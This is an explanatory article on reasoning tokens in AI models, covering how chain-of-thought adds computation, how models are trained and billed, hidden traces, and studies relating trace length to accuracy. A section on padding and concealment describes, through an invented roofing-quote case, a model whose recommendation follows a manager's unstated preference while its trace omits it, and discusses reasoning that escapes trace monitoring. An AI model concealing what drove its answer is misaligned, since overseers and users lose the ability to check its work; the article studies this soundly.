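# Reasoning tokens in AI models: how length relates to answer quality, and when the text is padding or concealment

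## What are reasoning tokens, and who can see them?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a working text before it answers. This text is the reasoning trace, which papers usually call the chain of thought, or CoT. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens. One request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's developer guide, and customers pay for them as they pay for the answer.

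### One token per pass

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The input text is split into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next. If $\mathrm{TF}$ stands for one pass through the stack, the first new token is $x_{n+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, the second is $x_{n+2} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1, \ldots, x_{n+1})$, and so on until the answer is complete.

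The developer fixes the number of layers when building the model, and it is the same for a one-word reply as for the last line of a proof. This limits how many steps can depend on one another within a single pass. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring the number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101 gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. Each number depends on the one before it, and for suitably chosen large divisors nobody knows a shortcut. A model that has to answer at once must fit every squaring into its layers, but if it can write down "97", it can read that number back as input and use all its layers for the next squaring.

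Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed, small depth can handle. With $T$ intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve, provided the lists of numbers inside the model grow slowly with the length of the input. They also trained transformers on four tasks, three of which, including repeated squaring, seem to require serial work. On those three, models without written steps either needed a great many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

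A reasoning trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, as both Li and colleagues and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) show. A trace that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal on sequential problems. These theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its internal numbers (its weights). They don't establish that training finds such a setting, or that any particular long trace is doing this kind of work. There is some evidence from trained models, though. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these models' internals, reports that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the base models they started from. The improvement comes from longer text rather than deeper computation per token.

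### Training and effort settings

Users could already get some of this benefit from ordinary chatbots by adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt. The training changed in 2024. That September, OpenAI released an early version of its model o1, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

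OpenAI described its method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started as a plain language model. A template told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each training question the model wrote 16 responses, and a program checked the final answers against known solutions, or ran the submitted code against tests. A response earned reward for a correct answer and for using the markers properly. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek then compared each response's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

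$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses use the markers properly, but only 4 are correct. Each correct response then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Each response gets a single score, so a decisive step and an unnecessary remark in it count equally. This helps explain why traces grow so long.

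During training, R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They came to include more checking and more second attempts, and their use of the word "wait" increased rather suddenly. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. Developers now commonly train on worked examples first and then apply reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for the finished R1.

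A reasoning effort setting lets the customer ask for more or less reasoning. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", with each model supporting part of it. Earlier settings took a budget in tokens, but Anthropic and Google have both deprecated those in favour of named levels, according to *Reasoning*, a guide to model-testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to the company's Claude models, describes effort as "soft guidance" and leaves strict limits to a separate cap on total tokens. That cap cuts the text off, sometimes before any answer has appeared, but doesn't make the model plan a shorter trace.

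Within a level, the length of the reasoning still varies with the question. Google says a request like "Where was DeepMind founded?" needs no reasoning, while an AIME problem deserves the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the chosen level as an upper limit and may write no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt. Other models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, always have reasoning switched on.

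Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across companies either. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists medium as the default for Gemini 4 Argon, while SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the guide to the Grok models, lists high as the default for Grok 4.7. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, defaults to max. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, V4 Pro has been running low-effort requests at high effort. An experiment "at high effort" on one model is therefore not directly comparable with one on another, and token counts are a safer guide than labels.

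### Who sees the trace

Most customers of the leading American developers never see the raw trace. What they can get in late 2026 is this:

| Developer and model | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary, if the customer asks for it | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Summary, if the customer asks for it | Yes |
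| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Summary, if the customer asks for it | Yes |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Summary | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 models | Full trace | None; the customer sends back the text itself when needed |

A model that pauses to run a search or wait for the user's next message works better if it gets its earlier reasoning back. The model's developer therefore gives the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer can't read but returns with the next request. OpenAI discards these copies if the customer switches to another model family or, with its newest models, edits the earlier conversation. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

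A summary differs from the trace in more than length. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If something is missing from a summary, the customer can't tell whether it was also missing from the trace. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, so a customer may know that a reply took 12,000 reasoning tokens without knowing what they contained. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, since several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

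When OpenAI launched o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the reasoning trace from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that a trace is useful to overseers only if the model is free to write it unaltered, so OpenAI should not train it to comply with policy or to please users. An untrained trace may contain things that OpenAI would not want to show users, so OpenAI reads it and users don't. This is a reasonable case for leaving the trace untrained, but a weaker one for hiding it from, say, an outside researcher who knows what an untrained trace is. Hiding it from that researcher has to be justified mostly by competitive advantage.

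Withholding the reasoning trace is a policy choice, not a technical necessity. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model also runs the software that produces each token, so they can read the whole trace. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss, which outputs its raw trace in a separate channel from the answer, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself do not provide raw traces. Much of the research on traces uses open-weight models for this reason, and its results may not carry over to models whose traces only their developers can read.

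### Computing and informing

A reasoning trace can help a model compute an answer, by holding intermediate results for later passes to build on, and can show a reader how the model reached it. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards only the first of these. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes such training as, in effect, a search for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. Those traces are not always easy to read; R1-Zero's, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the traces became more readable, but the model's performance fell slightly.

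Reasoning tokens that could be removed without changing the quality of the answer are padding, a failure of computing. Concealment is a failure of informing, in which the trace omits or disguises what determined the answer or action, whether or not the model intends it. Hu and colleagues also treat redundant and unfaithful reasoning as separate faults, each with its own literature.

Padding and concealment can occur in the same trace, as in this invented case. An office asks a model which of two roofing quotes to accept, and the request mentions that the manager likes firm B. The model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens about prices, guarantees and delivery dates, then recommends firm B. A tester cuts the trace off at various points and makes the model answer from there. From token 300 onwards, it always picks firm B and gives an equally good explanation. The last 700 tokens, which repeat the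 price comparison and check the dates again, are therefore padding. The tester then deletes the remark about the manager and reruns the request many times, and the model nearly always picks firm A. This shows concealment, because the remark decided the original recommendation but appears nowhere in the reasoning.

Cutting the trace to 300 tokens would make it cheaper but no less misleading. To make it honest, the model would have to add a sentence saying that the manager's preference had decided the recommendation. That sentence would count as padding under the definition above, since the recommendation would be the same without it, but it would be the most valuable sentence in the trace to anyone checking the model's work. Similarly, a second look at the dates that changes nothing in this run might catch a mistake in another request, so tokens that are useless in one run can be part of a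 practice that improves results over many.

Seeing the raw trace would not have helped the office in the roofing case, because the influence of the manager's remark was unwritten rather than hidden. Hidden reasoning is text that the developer withholds and could reveal by changing its policy. Unwritten reasoning is computation inside the network that leaves no readable trace in any token. Even OpenAI's own staff, with full access, would have read 1,000 tokens about guarantees and delivery dates.

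Some of the computation in every pass through the layers never becomes text. According to OpenAI's 2025 study, larger models do more computation per token, which gives them more opportunity to reason in the network's internal activity instead of in the trace. Extra tokens can also add computing capacity even when they are meaningless. In the experiments of *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), suitably trained transformers did better on certain problems when a row of dots stood between the question and the answer. The dots held no intermediate results, so a reader could not have learned from them how the model reached its answer. They gave the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, which helps with problems that split into independent parts but does not allow the long serial chains that written results make possible.

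## Does giving a model more reasoning improve its answers?

Models tend to write longer reasoning traces on harder questions, which they also get wrong more often. Comparing long traces with short ones therefore shows little about whether the extra text helped. A fair test keeps the questions the same and changes the amount of reasoning. Researchers have done this by forcing a model to stop early or continue, by switching between effort settings, and by training copies of one model to write at different lengths. With each method, more reasoning usually helps at first. Accuracy later flattens in some experiments and falls in others, and the outcome depends a good deal on how the extra reasoning was produced.

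### Forcing a model to carry on

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's gains from longer thinking. They trained an ordinary open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. They then controlled the length of its reasoning with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, their software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer at that point. To lengthen one, the software blocked that marker and added "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the "Wait" it went through the word again and found three.

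On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, forced continuation raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple* (2025), a reanalysis of this method, attributed most and perhaps all of the upward curve to the traces that were cut short. A model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished reasoning, so accuracy will rise between interrupted and complete traces even if continuing past the natural stopping point doesn't help. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, with the s1 model improving after the fourth one and getting worse after the fifth.

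Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed forced continuation much further. They ran three small open-weight models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, on three mathematics tests. Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every test. In one case, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

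Their explanation is that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more scattered. They illustrate it with answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, centred at a distance $d$ from the correct answer, and the reward is another bell curve, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, centred on the correct answer itself. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\, e^{-d^2/2s}, \qquad s = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2.$$

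This is largest when $s = d^2$. If a model's answers center on the wrong place, some scatter helps because a few of them land near the right answer, but beyond that point more scatter mostly moves answers further away. Any scatter hurts a model whose answers already center on the right place. Ghosal and colleagues found that answers to the same question became more varied as they added "Waits", and they call the early gains an illusion rather than better reasoning. They got up to 22% higher accuracy than with one long trace by splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and taking the majority answer.

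I̶n̶ these experiments, the extra reasoning starts at a point where the model was about to stop.

That makes them a harsh test, because a model that has already found the right answer can do little after a forced "Wait" except repeat itself or reconsider the answer. The decline is good evidence against forcing small models past their stopping point, but weaker evidence about what happens when a customer requests more effort from a current model.

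### Effort settings in late 2026

With an effort setting, the model still decides when to stop, and developers train their models to work at each level. The fullest late-2026 figures for a single model are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the model's scores on an index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, covers that organization's own benchmark, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize tested the model in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the adapted setup, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condensed long conversations.

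| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the index, going from low to medium added nine points and about 8 million output tokens, which include answers, code and commands as well as reasoning. Going from xhigh to max added two points and 22 million tokens, and doubled the time per task from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar curve. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score on an earlier version of the index rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while its output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 to 143.7 million tokens.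 Going from xhigh to max added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same flattening as typical of the models ARC Prize has tested.

None of these curves clearly peaks and then falls. Performance on particular tasks could still do so, since an average over many tests can rise while some of them get worse. Developers also have little reason to sell a "max" setting that does worse than "high" overall, so the available settings may stop before any decline.

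In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, more reasoning effort kept improving results up to the highest setting. The max run also cost less than the medium run, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, presumably because a model that works out a game early needs fewer turns to finish it. In the adapted setup, effort made almost no difference. Much of the benefit of extra reasoning in the standard setup may therefore have come from rediscovering things the model had already worked out and then lost.

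The score with effort set to "none" is twice the score at low effort, which looks odd. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports a similar result, with an index score of 45 on 12 million tokens, although the two index scores may come from different versions. The likely reason is that a model with its reasoning switched off can still reason in its answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances, but the models still answered at length a third of the time.

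This makes the benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is. Ariel and colleagues also forced short answers by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for working. They ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 16.0 points over the forced short answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for the answer alone. So "none" in the table probably means "no separate trace", and the low setting may give the model less written reasoning than no setting at all.

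### Newer models that write less

More reasoning usually raises a given model's score, but the models that write the most do not always score highest. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on its index, although GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. As a coding agent, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 with a third of the tokens that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used to score 55. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, by 42.4% to 30.3% with substantially fewer output tokens. The tie with Fable 5.1 depends on the choice of tests. Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2 on an earlier version of the index, which OpenAI uses in its own results table.

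OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's next models achieved better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model that no other model beat on both score and token use.

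Fable 5.1 was an exception, using about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found another: GPT-6.1 Sol gained four points over GPT-6 Sol but wrote roughly 10–30% more. Models also differ in much more than how much they reason, so comparing them can't show that writing less improves answers. These comparisons do show that some models make more progress per token than others, and that a long trace is weak evidence of a capable model.

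### Why accuracy can peak

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is also another chance to slip. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, turned this into a formula for the accuracy of a trace with $N$ steps:

$$A(N) = \alpha\,\big[(1 - E)(1 - \sigma)\big]^N$$

Here $E$ is the chance that the model gets the answer to a step wrong, which falls as the steps get smaller. The chance that the model sets up a step wrongly, for example by copying the wrong numbers, is $\sigma$, which rises with the difficulty of the whole problem but doesn't fall when the model adds steps. The constant $\alpha$ does not depend on $N$.

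For a simple example, set $\alpha = 1$ and suppose each step fails with chance $1/N^2$ because it is too large, and slips with chance 1% whatever its size:

| Steps | No step too large | No slips | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 98% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| 50 | 98% | 61% | 59% |

Nearly all failures come from trying to do too much in each step when there are two steps, and from slips when there are fifty. The best length is ten steps, where the two risks are equal. If the problem is harder, so that the chance of a step failing because it attempts too much is $4/N^2$, the best length rises to 20 steps, with 67% accuracy. If the model is more capable and that chance is $1/(4N^2)$, the best length falls to 5 steps, with 90% accuracy.

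Wu and colleagues proved both tendencies for a simple case in which the error rates are proportional to the difficulty. If $T$ is the number of operations in the problem and $M$ the number the model can handle in one step, the best number of steps is

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z+1},$$

where $Z$ depends on the slip rate but not on $M$. A model that can handle twice as much per step therefore needs half as many steps.

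Wu and colleagues then tested the idea on small transformers trained to add lists of numbers, where a control marker in the prompt set the amount of work per step. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. When they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model moved towards 5 steps. This is clean evidence because they chose the length and kept the problems the same, but long addition is a very simple kind of reasoning.

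The study's evidence from larger models comes from sampling 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones, though I would not put much weight on that figure.

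That gap is probably overstated, because the best length was chosen by comparing many small groups of solutions, and a small group can score highest by luck. The models were also chat models from 2024, which had no training in long reasoning.

*Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports that performance peaks at a certain reasoning length, across ten logic and tracking tasks and a wide range of models. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length rose steadily from grade-school problems to the hardest level of a competition set, and fell as models became more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the same two tendencies from a different theory. Its experiments showed no clear best length on the hardest AIME problems, although very long reasoning could still lower accuracy there.

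The claim that better models need shorter reasoning depends on Wu and colleagues' assumption that a more capable model takes larger steps but slips just as often. A model that instead improved by slipping less often should write more. In the example above, cutting the slip rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the best length from 10 steps to about 32, and the accuracy at that length from 82% to 94%. The formula also has no separate term for checking. A reasoning model that catches most of its own slips behaves like one with a low slip rate, so it can benefit from a much longer trace. This may be why GPT-6 Astra was still gaining at max effort, while chat models from 2024 did best with a handful of steps.

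### One answer or the most common answer

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (ICML), varied response length through training instead of forcing models to continue. They used reinforcement learning to train many versions of each of three small open-weight models. The versions differed mainly in how strongly the training favoured short responses. One method subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward, with a larger penalty on problems the model usually solved. Each version then wrote at the length it had learned, without interruption.

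In many of the tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. The clearest case was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME. Its best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell with length on two coding tests. The pattern was weaker for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly beat its best penalised version.

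Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. The longer versions kept improving on this measure even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Their most common answer was correct on more problems, but a larger share of their individual answers differed from it.

An invented example shows how longer reasoning can make a single answer less accurate but the most common answer more accurate. Suppose that, on ten problems, a version that writes briefly has the right most common answer on six, and gives it 90% of the time. A version that writes at length has the right most common answer on eight, but gives it only 60% of the time. If neither version ever gets its remaining problems right, the accuracy of a single answer falls from 54% to 48% with longer writing, while the accuracy of the most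 common answer rises from 60% to 80%.

The error-accumulation model could explain the spread. A step that is too large for the model may fail in much the same way on every attempt and produce a consistent wrong answer, whereas slips happen in different places and lead to different wrong answers. Longer reasoning replaces the first kind of failure with the second, and a majority vote can remove scattered errors but not consistent ones. Some of the disagreement could also come from responses that were cut off before finishing, because training stopped every response at 16,000 tokens and a version that averaged over 12,000 was close to that limit.

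These results count against part of Ghosal and colleagues' account, which treated the centre of the model's answers as fixed, so that longer reasoning could help only by scattering them. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, the centre improved. At least when a model has learned to write at length, the improvement is real, but a user who takes a single answer may not benefit from it. A user who generates several answers can recover it by taking a majority vote. Wu and colleagues counted votes only from the groups of similar-length traces whose answers agreed most. On 100 difficult science questions, this did better than an ordinary majority vote.

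### Where more reasoning still pays

Reasoning most clearly improves answers on problems with many dependent steps, such as mathematics, logic and unfamiliar games. Ariel and colleagues found large gains from written reasoning in mathematics and logic, but a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The stronger models in their panel gained more from reasoning than the weaker ones, compared with when they were forced to give short answers. The best length can still be shorter for stronger models, because a model can benefit greatly from reasoning and need little of it.

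Many individual questions seem to require a minimum number of reasoning tokens, rather than benefiting steadily from more. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried many prompts on chat models from 2024, asking them to reason in bullet points, in numbers only or in Chinese. For a given question, the prompts that produced enough tokens almost always led to the right answer, while those that produced fewer did not. Because this threshold varies between questions, average accuracy rises smoothly with length and then flattens. This may also explain why the low and medium settings differ so much on a mixed set of tasks, since a small increase in tokens can be enough for many questions to reach their thresholds.

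*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning improved accuracy on factual questions but that making it longer did not reliably improve accuracy further. With an average of 477 reasoning tokens, GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. On FRAMES, a test that requires combining several facts, it rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Part of the gain on FRAMES came from attempting more questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 14.6% of them correctly and 10.4% incorrectly, so it apparently gave no answer to the other three-quarters. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't derive it, however long it reasons, and on some tasks longer reasoning makes the answers worse.

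Customers choosing an effort setting will learn more from a small test on their own tasks than from published scores. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra report the model's best score across effort levels. The 99.9% they give for ARC-AGI-3 matches ARC Prize's result at high effort, while max effort scored 98.6%. That difference may be chance, but max brought no benefit there. In the standard setup, max scored eight points higher than high on the same games.

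## Why are wrong answers so often the longest ones?

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90 right, and it uses 8,000 on each hard question and gets 30 right. Its correct answers average 2,750 tokens and its wrong ones 7,125, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.61. Difficulty alone explains the pattern in this example, but someone who saw only the pooled answers might conclude that longer reasoning causes wrong answers.

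Real data have the same problem. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* that models wrote up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of a set of competition problems as on the easiest third. According to *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models also fail more often on mathematics problems with longer reference solutions. The models did not write those solutions, so length and failure can go together without one causing the other.

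### The same question, many times

Software normally picks each token partly at random, so a model that gets the same question many times will produce traces of different lengths. Comparing those traces removes the effect of the question's difficulty. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 128 responses to each problem from two small models. Even among responses to the same problem, longer ones were less accurate.

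Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, did a similar analysis of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2025 AIME. In 72% of the problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong. That percentage is based on fewer than 30 problems and one model. Microsoft had also trained the model with a reward that was lower for long correct answers, which may have strengthened the pattern.

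The broadest evidence comes from *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025), which found that shorter traces were more accurate for most of the ten models tested, in both mathematics and science. Each model produced 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. To compare traces within each question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's average length and score from those of each trace, then correlated the differences. In mathematics, the link was most consistent on the harder problems, while on easier ones a few DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

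To see how much this matters in practice, Hassid and colleagues generated 20 responses per question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each:

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
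| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Choosing the longest response lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points compared with choosing a random one. Choosing the shortest raised accuracy by 16 points for the Nemotron model but only 2 to 5 for the others, and on the 2025 AIME it lowered QwQ's accuracy from 72.3% to 66.7%. An unusually long response is therefore a fairly good sign that the answer is wrong, while an unusually short one is weaker evidence that it is correct. But on the hardest third of the science questions for each model, correct traces were no shorter than wrong ones.

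Hassid and colleagues used this to design a way of running models. The software starts several attempts at once, stops them all when the first three finish, and takes the majority answer. For a given number of reasoning tokens, this beat a vote among complete attempts, and it was up to 33% faster. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, had weaker results with a similar method. They generated 48 responses per question and took a vote among the shortest half. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this did worse than a vote among all 48 on all four tests, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. For a small Qwen3 model, it did better on two tests, worse on one and equally well on the other. Stopping early saves tokens, but I would not count on it to improve a majority vote.

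Responses can also be too short. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three small Qwen3 models in *To Think or Not to Think* and found that length mattered mainly on questions the models got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and fell for much shorter or longer ones. Some of this peak may come from the method, since measuring every response against the average of the correct ones tends to put correct responses near the middle. Length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved, as expected when the result hardly varies.

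### An early wrong turn

When wrong attempts at a question run longer than correct attempts at the same question, the most plausible explanation is that an early mistake caused both the extra length and the wrong answer. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because the question is the same. For example, a model might misread "diameter" as "radius" in a geometry problem, get an awkward number, check its arithmetic, try a second method with the same wrong figure and give up after 9,000 tokens. In another attempt, it might read the problem correctly and finish in 2,000. Stopping the first attempt at 2,000 tokens would still have produced a wrong answer, because the model had already misread the problem.

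Wang and colleagues tested part of this account. They kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of a fresh start. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% substantially lowered the chance of success, and longer openings lowered it further. The experiment shows that these models often fail to recover from a bad start even when they have plenty of tokens left, though the first 20% of a very long response can be a lot of text.

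This also fits the lopsided results in Hassid and colleagues' table. If most attempts go well and a few go wrong and run long, the longest of 20 will often be one of the bad ones, while the shortest will be only a little better than a typical attempt. Correct traces also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 used 188 of them per correct trace and 323 per wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the wrong ones recalculated numbers and contradicted themselves more often.

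If this is right, a long trace is mostly a symptom of a mistake. A user can reasonably trust it less, but making the model write less won't fix the mistake. Deliberately changing how long a model reasons is a different experiment, in which accuracy often rises with length before it falls.

### Do long traces mean the same thing in every model?

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted four models' responses to 150 competition problems by length into ten groups of 45.

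| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, ninth tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Average words, longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

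Zhai and colleagues conclude that a very long trace suggests the model is struggling if it comes from DeepSeek-R1 or its small offshoot, but not if it comes from QwQ or Qwen3, which routinely write long traces. They describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat, but it falls from 100% to 68.9% as traces get longer, then rises in the longest group by seven correct answers out of 45.

The contrast may be partly an artefact. The groups mix easy and hard problems, so some of each decline comes from the harder problems. Zhai and colleagues also report a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace, or roughly 6,000 words of ordinary English and fewer of mathematics. The longest traces from the two DeepSeek models average close to that limit. Those from QwQ and Qwen3 average well above it, so the limit apparently did not apply to them in the same way. A trace cut off by the limit has no final answer, and if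 the study counted such traces as wrong, that alone could produce much of DeepSeek-R1's steep decline.

Other results also count against a simple split between models. In Hassid and colleagues' experiment, which compared responses to the same question, picking QwQ's longest response lowered its score by 12 points. Chen and colleagues found strongly negative correlations between length and accuracy for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on four harder tests, from −0.63 to −0.95. They calculated these from only five groups of responses per test, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would for individual responses, and each group mixed responses to different questions. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that this model's longer responses are no more likely to be wrong. A simpler explanation is that most of the 150 problems were easy for it.

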